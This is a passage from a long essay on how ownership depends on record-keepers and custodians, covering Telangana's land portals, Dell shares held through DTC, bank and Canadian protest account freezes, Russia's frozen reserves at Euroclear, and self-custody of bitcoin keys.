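Officials later compared Dharani with a settlement register from 1956. Deccan Chronicle's *Massive discrepancies identified between Sethwar and Dharani land records* reported mismatches in the area, ownership and possession of land. Some people had received farm benefits for land that did not exist. These errors would have been much harder to detect if the government had thrown away the old register.

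Under the 2020 law, owners had to go to a civil court to correct even a misspelt name or a wrong land area in the Dharani portal, according to The News Minute's *How is Bhu Bharati, Telangana's new land records system, different from Dharani?* An official quoted in South First's *Dharani portal of Telangana* put some of the blame on owners, saying that they had not taken part in data verification and that some had entered the wrong survey numbers. That is probably true of some owners, but people who make clerical errors still need an easy, inexpensive way to fix them.

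A new state government replaced Dharani with a portal called Bhu Bharati in April 2025. Local revenue officials can now correct many entries, while the more senior district collector handles land worth more than 500,000 rupees. Deccan Chronicle's *Bhu Bharati portal goes live, replaces Dharani* describes several levels of appeal, up to a land tribunal. The law was clearly better, but thousands of people were still waiting for redress in June 2025, according to Dileep (2025) in *Landowners in Telangana left in lurch as Bhu Bharati deadlines keep shifting*.

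The new portal also had security problems. Telangana Today's *Bhu Bharati portal faces scrutiny as Telangana orders security overhaul* (2026) reported complaints that valuable parcels had passed to other people overnight. Officials told the revenue minister that the portal was vulnerable because its technology was similar to Dharani's, and the government ordered an entirely new system.

Deccan Chronicle's *Dharani Probes Pile Up, but No Action Yet* (2026) reported that a forensic audit had flagged more than 10,000 suspicious transactions on the old Dharani portal. The minister alleged that somebody had deliberately created flaws in Dharani and that certain logins had been deleted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ponguleti Orders Code Audit of Dharani Portal*. He belongs to a government that is investigating its political rivals, and the rivals make similar allegations about Bhu Bharati,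 so neither side's account is proof of fraud. But both sides describe the same weakness, which is that an insider could take someone's land by changing an entry and then remove the evidence.

### Unalterable records and large claims

A blockchain could help with deleted evidence. Many computers hold copies of this shared record, and each batch of entries is mathematically tied to the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. In the late 2010s, Georgia's land registry began publishing digital fingerprints of its title records on Bitcoin's blockchain for this reason. But a record may have been wrong from the start. If Telangana had put its records on a blockchain in 2020, the blockchain would have preserved the wrong areas and the omission of owners. Someone also needs authority to add a correction when a court finds a forgery, or to register an heir when an owner dies without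 passing on a cryptographic key, and owners would depend on that person much as they now depend on a registrar.

Compensation is also harder to rely on when many entries are wrong at once. HM Land Registry's annual report says the risk of a cyberattack increased in 2025-26 and was above the level the registry is willing to accept. An intruder who changed the owner on one title in every 10,000 would affect about 2,700 titles, worth roughly £900 million at the average value, while the registry's revenue for the year was £500.6 million.

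The losses would probably be much smaller than that, because backups should expose the changes and a court might well refuse to treat an intruder's entry as a registration. The state could also pay claims out of taxes. But each owner might first have to show what the register used to contain, and an owner with a dated official copy of the old entry would find that much easier than one who had only viewed it online.

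## Shares and bank money held through intermediaries

Most people who buy shares in an American company never appear on its register of shareholders. In September 2013, when Dell's shareholders voted on whether to sell the computer maker to a group that included its founder, about 87% of the shares were registered in the name of Cede & Co. Cede is the nominee of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which means it appears on registers on DTC's behalf. DTC holds the shares for banks and brokers.

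Wall Street adopted this arrangement after a crisis in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when firms could not keep up with the paperwork. The federal government responded with a policy of keeping the certificates in one place and recording trades as entries in accounts. *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc.* (Laster, 2016), an opinion of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes the resulting chain. Dell's agent kept the register, which listed Cede. DTC keeps accounts showing how many shares each of more than 800 banks and brokers has. Each bank or broker keeps accounts for its own customers, some of which are funds with investors of their own.

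A custodian is a bank, broker or depository that holds assets for other people. If two customers of one broker trade with each other, only the broker's records change. If they use different brokers, DTC's records change too. Dell's register stays the same either way. This makes trading fast, but it makes an investor's proof of ownership an entry in a private firm's records.

### What the investor can demand

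Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have enacted, gives an investor who holds shares through a broker a "security entitlement" instead of direct ownership of particular shares. The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version of the law, describes an entitlement as a package of rights against the broker and the property the broker holds. It is a good example of property as a bundle of rights, and nearly all of these rights are against the broker.

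Under Wisconsin's enacted version, a broker must keep enough shares to match what it owes its customers, collect dividends and account for them. A customer can tell the broker how to vote, when to sell, and whether to move the holding to another broker. If the broker transfers shares on an order the customer never authorised, it must restore them or pay damages.

The account agreement can weaken these duties, because a broker satisfies most of them by doing what the investor agreed to. The duties also do not require a broker to do anything another law forbids. If the government lawfully freezes an account, the broker can refuse the investor's orders without breaching its duty.

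An investor generally can't enforce an entitlement against anyone else in the chain. If a broker wrongly sells its customers' shares and then goes bust, the customers can't recover the shares from a buyer who paid and took control of them, unless the buyer colluded with the broker. By contrast, a landowner in a state with a register of deeds generally keeps the land if someone forges a deed to it.

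The official comment defends this rule by pointing out that the buyer may be a pension fund or another broker with customers of its own. Taking the shares back would often just move the loss from one set of investors to another, and buyers who feared this would have to investigate every seller. That is a good argument for the market as a whole, but the rule leaves a dishonest broker's customers dependent on regulators and a compensation fund.

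### A broker with too few shares

Suppose a broker owes 100 clients ten shares each but holds only 900. Under Article 8, each client has an equal interest in the 900, or nine shares. Clients who bought first get no priority. At $50 a share, each client is $50 short.

The broker's ordinary creditors can't claim any of the 900 shares until the clients have received what they are owed. A lender that took some of the shares as security for a loan ranks ahead of the clients if it has "control", which roughly means it can sell the shares without the broker's further help. The D.C. Council publishes an example in which a lender gets control because the shares move into its own account at the clearing house. If a lender has control of 200 of the 900 shares and its loan is worth at least that much, the clients are left with 700, or seven each. Without control, the lender ranks behind the clients,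 who share all 900.

American regulations forbid brokers to pledge their customers' fully paid shares to secure their own borrowing. But if a broker pledges them anyway, a lender with control of the shares still ranks ahead of the customers unless it colluded with the broker.

When an American broker fails, the liquidation usually pools all customer property instead of dividing it company by company. Suppose another 100 clients of the same broker each have ten shares in a second company, also worth $50 each, and none of those shares are missing. The broker owes its customers $100,000 in total and has $95,000, so everyone gets 95%, and the second group shares a loss that did not affect its own shares.

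The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a non-profit body that Congress created, would then make up the difference for all 200 clients. SIPC's *Investor FAQs* gives the limit as $500,000 per customer, including no more than $250,000 for cash. If a broker had 90% of its customers' property, an investor with a $10 million claim would be missing $1 million, and SIPC would cover only half of that. SIPC doesn't cover falls in the market price.

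If a broker fails while holding shares registered in a customer's own name, those shares are outside the pool and the customer gets them back outright.

### T. Rowe Price votes for a deal it opposed

The fund manager T. Rowe Price said publicly that the $13.75 a share offered for Dell was far too little. In Delaware, a shareholder who doesn't vote for a merger can ask a court to set a fair price for the shares, a remedy called appraisal. T. Rowe's funds and clients held about 31 million Dell shares, mainly through State Street, a custodian bank.

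T. Rowe had to vote at so many company meetings that its software filled in default instructions. For a merger that management supported, the default was "for". The instructions went to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that handles voting for investors, and then to Broadridge, which cast the votes. Broadridge got its authority to vote from State Street, which got that authority from DTC and Cede.

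In July 2013, a T. Rowe specialist changed the instruction to "against", and confirmed it three times as Dell kept postponing the meeting. On 4 September, ISS's system created a new record for the meeting, which replaced the old one and deleted the instruction. T. Rowe's system filled in the new record with the default vote, which went to ISS automatically. Nobody on T. Rowe's voting team logged in to check. Broadridge then voted the shares in favour of the merger.

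T. Rowe began to investigate only in 2014, after eight of the funds disclosed their votes and people asked why they had supported the deal. The error hadn't decided the result, since shareholders outside the buyout group had approved the merger by about 734 million votes to 400 million, but it put the right to appraisal at risk.

The judge, Travis Laster, accepted that T. Rowe had made a mistake but ruled in May 2016 that the shares did not qualify for appraisal because of how Cede, the registered holder, had voted them. In three earlier cases, investors had kept their appraisal rights because nobody could tell how Cede had voted particular shares. This time, Broadridge's more detailed records made it possible to tell, so the investors lost those rights.

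Laster held that investors who choose to use intermediaries take the risk that those intermediaries will make errors. He was more sympathetic about mistakes at DTC, which was in the chain because of federal policy rather than investor choice, but T. Rowe had chosen to rely on ISS. Some other T. Rowe clients had already lost their appraisal rights because their custodian banks had moved share certificates from Cede's name into the names of other nominees. The law required the same registered holder throughout.

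In Hohfeld's terms, Cede had the power to vote, and T. Rowe had a claim that Cede follow its instructions. T. Rowe had publicly opposed the deal, but its system sent a default instruction that no person had chosen for that meeting. The court gave effect to that instruction, so Cede's power was exercised through a default and T. Rowe lost a valuable right.

Later that month, the court valued Dell at $17.62 a share. T. Rowe Price (2016) announced that it would pay its clients up to about $194 million for the difference in price and the interest they would have earned. The price difference alone was about $120 million on 31 million shares. Fortune (2016) suggested that the firm wanted to look less silly and perhaps avoid a lawsuit. T. Rowe Price later recovered $100 million from insurance, according to *T. Rowe results should get boost from $100 million insurance recovery*.

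Delaware's Supreme Court overturned the $17.62 valuation in 2017, so the clients may have received more because of the mistake than they would have from the appraisal. They were fortunate that their manager had $1.9 billion in cash and investments and a reputation to protect. The ruling itself gave them only the merger price, without interest.

### Why investors use intermediaries anyway

For most investors, the chain of intermediaries is cheaper and safer than the alternatives, even though the Dell vote makes it look absurd. One reason is netting, which means setting debts off against each other. Suppose broker A owes B 100 shares, B owes C 80, and C owes A 50, all due the same day. Settling each debt separately would take three deliveries totalling 230 shares. With a clearing house in the middle, A delivers 50 shares, B receives 20 and C receives 30. The brokers need far fewer shares and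 much less cash on hand, and each has fewer chances to default.

Intermediaries also make errors easier to fix. A broker that acts on a forged order has to put the shares back even if the thief has vanished, whereas the owner of a stolen paper certificate might have to find the thief first. The fund that compensates customers of failed brokers also depends on having brokers that regulators can inspect and charge for membership.

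American investors who don't want to hold shares through intermediaries can often ask the company's agent to put them on the register directly. This removes the broker and DTC from the chain but makes selling slower. Few investors do it, which suggests that they value speed more than being on the register, or that they don't know about the option.

### Tokenised shares

A tokenised security is one whose record of holders is kept wholly or partly on a blockchain. This could remove the intermediaries if the company treated the blockchain as its shareholder register, but one of the most important American projects keeps them.

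In December 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told DTC that they would not recommend action against it over a three-year tokenisation pilot. Under the pilot, DTC's members may hold tokens that represent their security entitlements to large American companies' shares, some index funds and US government debt. They can send the tokens directly to one another's approved wallets. But Cede stays on each company's register, and DTC's records of the tokens remain the official ones. DTC can also reverse transfers to deal with errors, lost tokens and wrongdoing.

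SEC staff described other designs for tokenized shares in January 2026. A company can issue tokens itself, or a third party can hold shares and issue tokens against them. A third party can also sell tokens that only follow a share's price, and the holder may then have no claim to a share. Securities law applies to all of these designs, but a buyer still needs to know who is on the company's register and what that person owes the token holder.

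Tokens may make settlement faster and allow it at night and on weekends. They could also have prevented T. Rowe's mistake by replacing the separate records of the vote with a single shared one, but not if that record had the wrong default. DTC's ability to reverse transfers protects investors from thieves, but courts and governments can also order DTC to use it, as they already order stablecoin issuers to freeze tokens.

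### Money in a bank

A bank deposit is legally a debt that the bank owes the depositor. The official comment that the D.C. Council publishes contrasts this with a securities account, where the broker agrees to keep assets that match its customers' claims. A bank may lend or invest what customers deposit. If it fails, depositors rely on deposit insurance, up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in America and usually £120,000 in Britain, and on whatever the bank's assets sell for.

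Because a deposit is only a claim against the bank, the bank can block access to it by refusing to act. Banks are also legally required to look for signs of money laundering, and they use software for much of this work. The software compares payments with fixed rules and with the customer's past behaviour, and may produce an alert when, for example, a customer makes several cash deposits just below a reporting threshold. The bank can hold a payment while an analyst investigates. If the analyst remains suspicious, the bank reports the customer to a financial intelligence agency.

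The agency doesn't necessarily decide what happens to the account. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, an official of the Canadian agency said the agency gives banks no instructions and has no part in freezing accounts.

In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money risks committing an offence if it makes the payment without consent from the National Crime Agency. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the payment can stay blocked for another 31 days, and a court can extend that. The bank may also commit an offence if it tells the customer that it has reported its suspicion.

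In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank* (2006), the Court of Appeal refused to order a bank to make a payment it had delayed because it suspected crime. The bank needed only to think there was a more than fanciful possibility of crime. So a customer can have a good claim to the money and be unable to use it, without knowing why. The bank may later close the account even if nobody proves a crime. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British rules normally require the bank to give 90 days' notice of closure and an explanation, with exceptions for suspected crime.

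Official error rates for freezes are hard to find. The closest figure may be from Europol, the EU's police agency, which reported in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further. The other 90% weren't necessarily wrong, because the authorities may not have had time to pursue them. The figure also leaves out alerts that banks dismissed without filing a report.

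Software that flags money laundering is likely to raise many false alarms because few customers launder money. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers, and its software flags 90% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 launderers and 9,990 innocent people. If the bank automatically froze every flagged account, it would freeze the accounts of about eleven innocent customers for each launderer.

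An analyst who checks alerts before a freeze could clear most of the innocent customers, and a better AI system might do the same. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent customer in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the ratio of innocent to guilty customers flagged would fall to about one to one. Even with that improvement, 999 innocent customers would still lose access to their money.

### Canada's freezes of February 2022

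In early 2022, protesters against Canada's pandemic rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February, the federal government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act. According to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), this was the first use of the Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. The government then targeted the protesters' bank accounts.

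Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (Government of Canada, 2022) defined a "designated person" as anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the protests that the emergency regulations banned. It required financial institutions to stop dealing in such a person's property, stop providing them with financial services, and report the property to the police or the intelligence service without delay. The Logic listed banks, credit unions, crowdfunding platforms and payment processors among the firms covered.

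The order didn't name anyone. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal police force, passed information to the banks, which had to decide whether a customer met the definition. An official acknowledged in testimony on openparliament.ca that the government could already go to court to have money frozen, but the order let the police share information with banks and the banks act on it without waiting for a judge.

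Financial institutions froze about 280 accounts containing roughly 8 million Canadian dollars. The customers still owned their claims on the banks but couldn't use them. The order also shielded institutions from civil lawsuits for complying, which took away the usual remedy against a bank that wrongly refuses to pay. The government ended the emergency on 23 February.

Police officers and bank staff made many of the decisions, so the freezes were not fully automated. But the government needed only the cooperation of firms that already controlled the accounts, and didn't have to send anyone to seize cash or persuade the protesters to hand it over.

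A public inquiry decided in 2023 that the government had been justified in using the Emergencies Act (Unpublished, *Federal Court of Appeal decision on use of Emergencies Act expected Friday*, 2026). The Federal Court disagreed in 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld its decision in January 2026. According to a summary of the appeal ruling (Federal Court of Appeal, *2026 FCA 6*, 2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency as the Act defined it, or that existing laws couldn't deal with the protests.

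The appeal court accepted that the economic order had an important purpose but called its implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". It held that the order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches because it made institutions disclose customers' property without a warrant. That finding covered only the disclosures, but the freezes depended on the declaration of emergency, which the court held the government had no legal authority to make.

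On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal in the Emergencies Act case (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). The government accuses the lower courts of second-guessing it with hindsight (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has promised to defend its victory (CCLA, *Emergencies Act Case*, 2026).

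Ministers in a crisis must act on incomplete information, as the government argues, and the Act allows for this by requiring reasonable grounds instead of certainty. The appeal court found that the government hadn't met even this standard. Its ruling came almost four years after the emergency ended, too late to help anyone who had needed frozen money for rent in February 2022. A customer facing a longer freeze would have more time to go to court, but might be unable to pay a lawyer because their money was frozen.

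## The frozen reserves of the Russian central bank

The Canadian protesters lost access to their accounts for days. Russia's central bank has been unable to use about half of its foreign reserves since February 2022, even though it has the backing of a state and can afford any lawyer.

A central bank keeps reserves, mostly foreign bonds, deposits and gold, to support its currency and pay for imports in an emergency. Russia had about $640 billion in reserves when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It stored its gold at home but held many of its euro, dollar and sterling assets through custodians abroad. On 28 February 2022, four days into the invasion, the EU banned transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves. The United States and Britain imposed similar bans at about the same time.

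The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* puts the frozen assets at about €300 billion, though other estimates are nearer $300 billion. More than €180 billion was at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks, brokers and governments, much as DTC does in New York.

The bans made it illegal for custodians to carry out the owner's instructions. This is called immobilisation, a legal order that stops an owner from moving or using an asset but does not transfer title to anyone else.

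### How the bonds turned into cash

Suppose the central bank held €100 million of a government's bonds through Euroclear, and the bonds matured after the freeze. The government repaid the €100 million on time, and Euroclear credited it to the central bank's cash account. The freeze prevented the central bank from withdrawing the money or buying another bond with it. As more bonds matured, cash built up at Euroclear. Euroclear (2022) reported that the balance sheet of its banking arm had grown by €88.7 billion in a year, to €119.9 billion at the end of September 2022.

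This changed the central bank's legal position without any transfer of title. The central bank had chosen to lend to governments, but it became a creditor of a Belgian bank, because a bank deposit is only a debt.

At the end of June 2026, €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet related to sanctioned Russian assets, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The €202 billion includes money owed to sanctioned Russian clients other than the central bank. At the end of September, the figure was €204 billion out of €244 billion, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's report on the company's third-quarter results, *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026).

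Euroclear invests the cash and earns interest on it. Interfax (2026), a Russian news agency, lists the yearly income as €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025. Lower interest rates have reduced the income since 2024. Euroclear earned another €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which brings the total to about €20.7 billion.

The EU takes a large share of this income for Ukraine. Under a regulation of May 2024, depositories must hand over the profits made since 15 February 2024 from reinvesting the Russian central bank's money. Euroclear set aside €3.3 billion of the €5 billion it earned this way in 2025, and €2.4 billion of the €3.6 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026. Belgium also taxes the income, and Euroclear keeps what remains as a buffer against its legal risks. About €8 billion had gone to Ukraine by October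 2026. The G7 countries have also lent Ukraine money they expect to recover from future profits, so they would lose a source of repayment if the freeze ended.

The EU holds that Euroclear owes the central bank the cash but no interest on it, so the profits on that cash never belonged to Russia. That may well be the correct reading of Euroclear's terms, but an owner who was free to withdraw the money would not have kept €200 billion in an account that paid nothing. At 2% annual inflation, €200 billion that earns no interest loses about €19 billion of its purchasing power in five years.

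### What the central bank still has

Before the freeze, the central bank had a power in Hohfeld's sense, because it could put Euroclear under a duty to move an asset by sending an instruction. It can still send instructions, but it now has a disability, because they no longer create that duty. Euroclear also no longer has the privilege of obeying them.

The central bank still has a claim to be repaid, and Euroclear still records the debt, but no EU court will order Euroclear to pay while the ban lasts. The claim resembles the "imperfect" rights that Frydrych described, except that a change in the law could make it fully enforceable again. Euroclear is still technically able to pay, so its staff could start moving the money as soon as the ban ended.

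Immunity is the hardest of Hohfeld's terms to apply here. The central bank has kept its title to the reserves, so nobody has yet used a power to take that title away. But it has lost its power to give instructions about them. Under EU law, it had therefore been subject to a liability all along, because the EU's member governments, acting together in the Council, could remove that power. The main legal dispute about the freeze is whether international law gave the central bank an immunity against this.

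### From six-month renewals to an open-ended freeze

The ban on dealing with the central bank's assets originally depended on sanctions that expired unless all 27 EU governments agreed to renew them every six months. Any one government could therefore have released the assets by refusing. Hungary's government, which was friendlier to Moscow than most, repeatedly threatened to block sanctions.

On 12 December 2025, the Council adopted Regulation 2025/2600, which prohibits transferring the assets back to the Russian central bank. The prohibition has no fixed end date and is meant to last until Russia has stopped the war and compensated Ukraine, and the situation no longer threatens serious economic difficulties for the EU. The Council based the regulation on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers measures for economic difficulties and requires only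 a qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation.

Opponents said the Council had relabelled a foreign policy decision as an economic one to avoid a veto. The Council's supporters could reply that suddenly releasing some €200 billion to a country at war on the EU's border would also be an economic problem. Both descriptions seem accurate, and the EU courts will have to decide whether the economic one is enough to justify using Article 122.

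The change made Russia's position much worse. Previously, Russia needed to persuade only one government to block one renewal. Now it needs a majority to lift the prohibition or a court to strike it down.

Ministers made all of these decisions by negotiation and vote. Euroclear's systems at most rejected instructions that the company was legally required to refuse. The case is therefore weak evidence about automated enforcement. Like the Canadian freezes, it is better evidence of how easily governments can reach an owner through custodians.

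### The loan that EU leaders dropped

In late 2025, EU leaders considered a "reparations loan". Euroclear would lend its Russian cash balances to the EU, which would lend the money to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. On paper, the Russian central bank would lose nothing, because Euroclear would still owe it the same amount. Euroclear would hold an EU promise to repay instead of cash.

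The two debts could fall due at different times. If the freeze ended before Russia paid reparations, the central bank could demand its money at once, while Euroclear was still waiting to be repaid. The credit rating agency Fitch put Euroclear on watch for a possible downgrade because of this risk.

The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed the plan because he feared that Belgium would have to pay for it. In December 2025, EU leaders chose instead to borrow €90 billion jointly on the financial markets for Ukraine. They reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay that loan later. Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026) says that the leaders had decided not to proceed with the reparations loan "at this stage". Fitch then removed its warning.

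De Wever was protecting Belgium and had no wish to favour Moscow, but his resistance helped keep the central bank's cash where it was. The bank benefited because the plan needed the cooperation of people with different interests, even though none of them supported it.

The argument revived in 2026. In November, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that the company could not survive a unilateral confiscation or forced transfer of the assets, however much capital it held, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). Her main worry was hasty, poorly drafted legislation from Brussels. Euroclear's shareholders, which include the Belgian state, would have to help first in a crisis, so Belgian taxpayers could end up paying.

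Urbain has an obvious interest in saying this, but the figures support her. Euroclear had core capital of about €9.2 billion in June 2026, and its Russian balances were about 22 times as large. If the EU took the cash and any court with power over Euroclear's other assets ruled that Euroclear still owed the debt, the company could not pay. The EU could reduce that danger by cancelling the debt under its own law or guaranteeing Euroclear's losses. But cancelling the debt would plainly be expropriation, and a guarantee would leave the member states liable for the money.

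### Lawful countermeasure or breach of immunity

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is permitted as a response to another state's wrongdoing. It has to be proportionate, aim to make the wrongdoer meet its obligations, and be reversible as far as possible. Supporters of the freeze argue that it qualifies because Russia invaded a neighbour and owes it compensation, and can get its assets back by ending the war and paying. The freeze is much easier to defend than confiscation because Russia still owns the assets.

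One difficulty is that Russia invaded Ukraine, not Belgium, so Belgium would be taking any countermeasures on Ukraine's behalf. The law on whether states may do this is unsettled. The argument for allowing it is strongest when a state has broken an obligation it owes to all states, and the ban on wars of aggression is one of the clearest examples.

Another difficulty is state immunity, which gives a foreign central bank's property special protection. The EU's defenders point out that the traditional rule restrains courts, for example by stopping a private creditor from seizing the bank's reserves to enforce a judgment, and they argue that it does not apply to a government that freezes assets by regulation. The central bank and its supporters answer that immunity would give little protection if it stopped courts from holding the money but let governments hold it indefinitely.

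A freeze that lasts for decades would be hard to distinguish from an expropriation. In the Livorno case, the European Court of Human Rights found no expropriation because the company could still let or sell the flat. The Russian central bank can't withdraw its cash, spend it or earn interest on it. The freeze could last that long because rebuilding Ukraine will cost more than the frozen reserves are worth. If Russia must compensate Ukraine in full before the freeze ends, it may never have a financial reason to comply.

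The argument that the freeze is a countermeasure still seems stronger than the argument against it, because the debt remains on Euroclear's books and the EU could release the money at any time. The argument weakens with each year the freeze lasts, and any use of the cash that Euroclear couldn't reverse would also weaken it.

### A judgment from Moscow and a lawsuit in Brussels

The Russian central bank sued Euroclear in the Moscow Arbitration Court, which is a state commercial court despite its name. The court heard the case in closed session and awarded the bank 18.17 trillion roubles, or about €200 billion, on 15 May 2026. It allowed immediate enforcement on 26 May and issued a writ of execution on 2 June, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

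Euroclear doesn't accept the court's jurisdiction, but it appealed and lost on 16 July. A higher court rejected its further appeal in October, as reported in Ведомости's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear Bank на взыскание 200 млрд евро убытков* (2026) and confirmed by BRF's *Euroclear scheitert mit Revision vor russischer Justiz*.

Euroclear sued the central bank in the Brussels enterprise court to block the Moscow judgment, and the first hearing took place in late June, according to BRF's *Euroclear verklagt russische Zentralbank vor Brüsseler Unternehmensgericht*.

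The Council of the EU then strengthened Euroclear's position by adopting Regulation 2026/1848 on 23 July. According to *The EU-Russian Legal Battle over Sanctions Continues* (2026), an article on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, EU states must now refuse to recognise a much wider range of Russian judgments connected with sanctions. An EU court can also order a Russian claimant not to enforce such a judgment "in any jurisdiction". If the claimant disobeys, the court can impose a financial penalty, payable to the company that asked for the order.

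The ban on recognition protects Euroclear only inside the EU. The orders are meant to stop the central bank from enforcing its judgment in a third country where Euroclear has assets. The penalty must be proportionate to the loss Euroclear could suffer, so it might be enormous. The obvious place to collect it would be the central bank's balance at Euroclear, although state immunity and the freeze would be obstacles.

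The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) cites Russian laws and court practice that let claimants win judgments against EU companies over contracts affected by sanctions to justify the change. The central bank thinks the Council had one company in mind. On 15 September, the bank asked the EU's General Court to annul the relevant part of the regulation, which it called an attempt to interfere in the Belgian case. It had already challenged Regulation 2025/2600 in the same court, and both challenges are pending.

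At a hearing in Brussels on 3 November, the central bank's lawyers said that "miraculous changes" in the July regulation had fixed legal problems they had raised earlier. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that they asked the court to send a bailiff and an IT expert to Euroclear's headquarters to preserve any evidence of contacts with EU institutions. They also asked for a penalty of €500,000 for each day of delay, up to €10 million. The court has scheduled pleadings for February and March 2027.

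The timing suggests that lawmakers knew about the case, and a party whose opponent gets a helpful new law in the middle of a lawsuit has reason to complain. But the regulation covers any EU company in the same situation, and one would expect a depository that has to apply sanctions to meet the officials who write them. Russia has been changing its own rules too. According to EAPIL, a law of July 2026 lets a Russian court cancel foreign investors' rights to buy back businesses they gave up after the invasion. The court can do this even if the contract sent disputes to a court or arbitrator abroad, and complying with sanctions can count against the investor.

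So far, the custodian's location has decided which judgment matters. The Moscow court has awarded the central bank almost everything it asked for, but the €200 billion hasn't moved. Fitch confirmed Euroclear's AA rating in July 2026, even though a judgment 20 times the size of a company's capital would normally ruin it, noting that EU law doesn't recognise such rulings. Russian courts do have power over what Euroclear holds in Russia. Of the €233 million in direct costs that Euroclear attributed to sanctions and Russian countermeasures in the first nine months of 2026, €162 million was to cover claims in Russian courts. A court in a third country could still enforce the Moscow judgment against assets there.

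Although Russia is a nuclear power, its central bank is in much the same position as a landlord waiting for possession of a flat. To make progress against Euroclear, it has had to ask a Belgian judge to send a bailiff. Its gold was safer because no foreign custodian held it, although Western sanctions made it harder to sell. Owners of digital assets can try to get the same protection by holding the cryptographic keys themselves.

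## Whether holding your own cryptographic keys gives direct command

In the 1990s the American computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. A vending machine is a primitive example, since it releases a drink when someone pays, without buyer and seller having to trust each other. *Smart Contracts* extends the idea to any valuable property that people control digitally. In *Rights, Remedies, and Security Models*, Szabo described computer security as an attempt to build a "self-enforcing subset of law".

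Szabo (1998), in *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority*, also wanted to protect titles from the people who keep the records. He observed that in periods of upheaval or oppression, people had often taken land by forging or destroying public records. He proposed that many computers each keep a copy of the register, and that a title move only when its owner signed the transfer with a cryptographic key, so that no single registrar could rewrite the record. He accepted that armed men could still take the land itself, but he thought the surviving records would continue to embarrass them.

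### How a key moves a coin

Bitcoin, which began running in 2009, applies a similar design to an asset that exists only as entries in a shared ledger. Each owner has a private key, a very large secret number, and a public key that software easily calculates from it. Nobody has published a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one. Self-custody means holding one's own private key instead of leaving it with an intermediary.

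A signature proves that someone knows the private key without revealing it. A toy version replaces each power of 2 with its remainder after division by 23. The owner's private key is 7, and the public key is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. To sign a transfer, the owner picks a fresh secret number, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. A fixed formula turns the 8, the public key and the text of the transfer into another number, say 4. The owner then calculates 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. The remainders repeat every 11 powers, so the owner can reduce 31 to 9. The signature is the pair 8 and 9.

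Anyone can check the signature by working out 2⁹ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 6, and 8 × 13⁴, which also leaves 6. The two agree because 2 to the power (3 + 4 × 7) equals 2³ × (2⁷)⁴. The checker never learns the private key, 7. If a thief changes the recipient's name, the formula almost certainly gives something other than 4 and the signature fails. With numbers this small, a thief could find the 7 by trial and error. Bitcoin's newer signatures follow the same steps, but with points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, and with private keys up to 78 digits long.

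The owner's software sends the signed transfer to the network. Thousands of computers independently check that the coins exist, that nobody has spent them and that the signature matches the key that controls them. About every ten minutes, one of the competing operators, called miners, adds a batch of valid transfers to the ledger and collects the fees. After about an hour, a transfer is very hard to undo.

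For an asset that exists only on a shared ledger, holding your own keys comes closer to direct command than anything a landlord, a shareholder or the Russian central bank has. The owner can make a payment without a registrar examining their documents or a bank deciding whether it looks suspicious. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* argues that shared ledgers make it easier to enforce secure contracts without recourse to the state. During the Canadian protests of February 2022, an Ontario court ordered Nunchuk, a maker of wallet software, to freeze certain users' bitcoin. Nunchuk replied that it couldn't, because it had never held their keys. A refugee can also take their savings across a border by memorising the twelve words from which a wallet rebuilds its keys.

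### The people who keep the ledger

A key-holder still needs other people to run the software and agree on its results. In 2016, a program called The DAO raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, to invest on its members' behalf. Its withdrawal code mistakenly paid members before reducing their recorded balances. On 17 June, an attacker used a program that requested another payment each time it received one. Because the balance had not yet changed, The DAO kept paying until about 3.6 million ether was gone.

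Someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter arguing that the code was the contract, so taking the ether was legal. The code had run as written, but The DAO's rules also kept the ether locked up for several weeks, and Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software with a one-off exception. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July, which moved the ether, without the attacker's signature, to a program from which members could get their money back.

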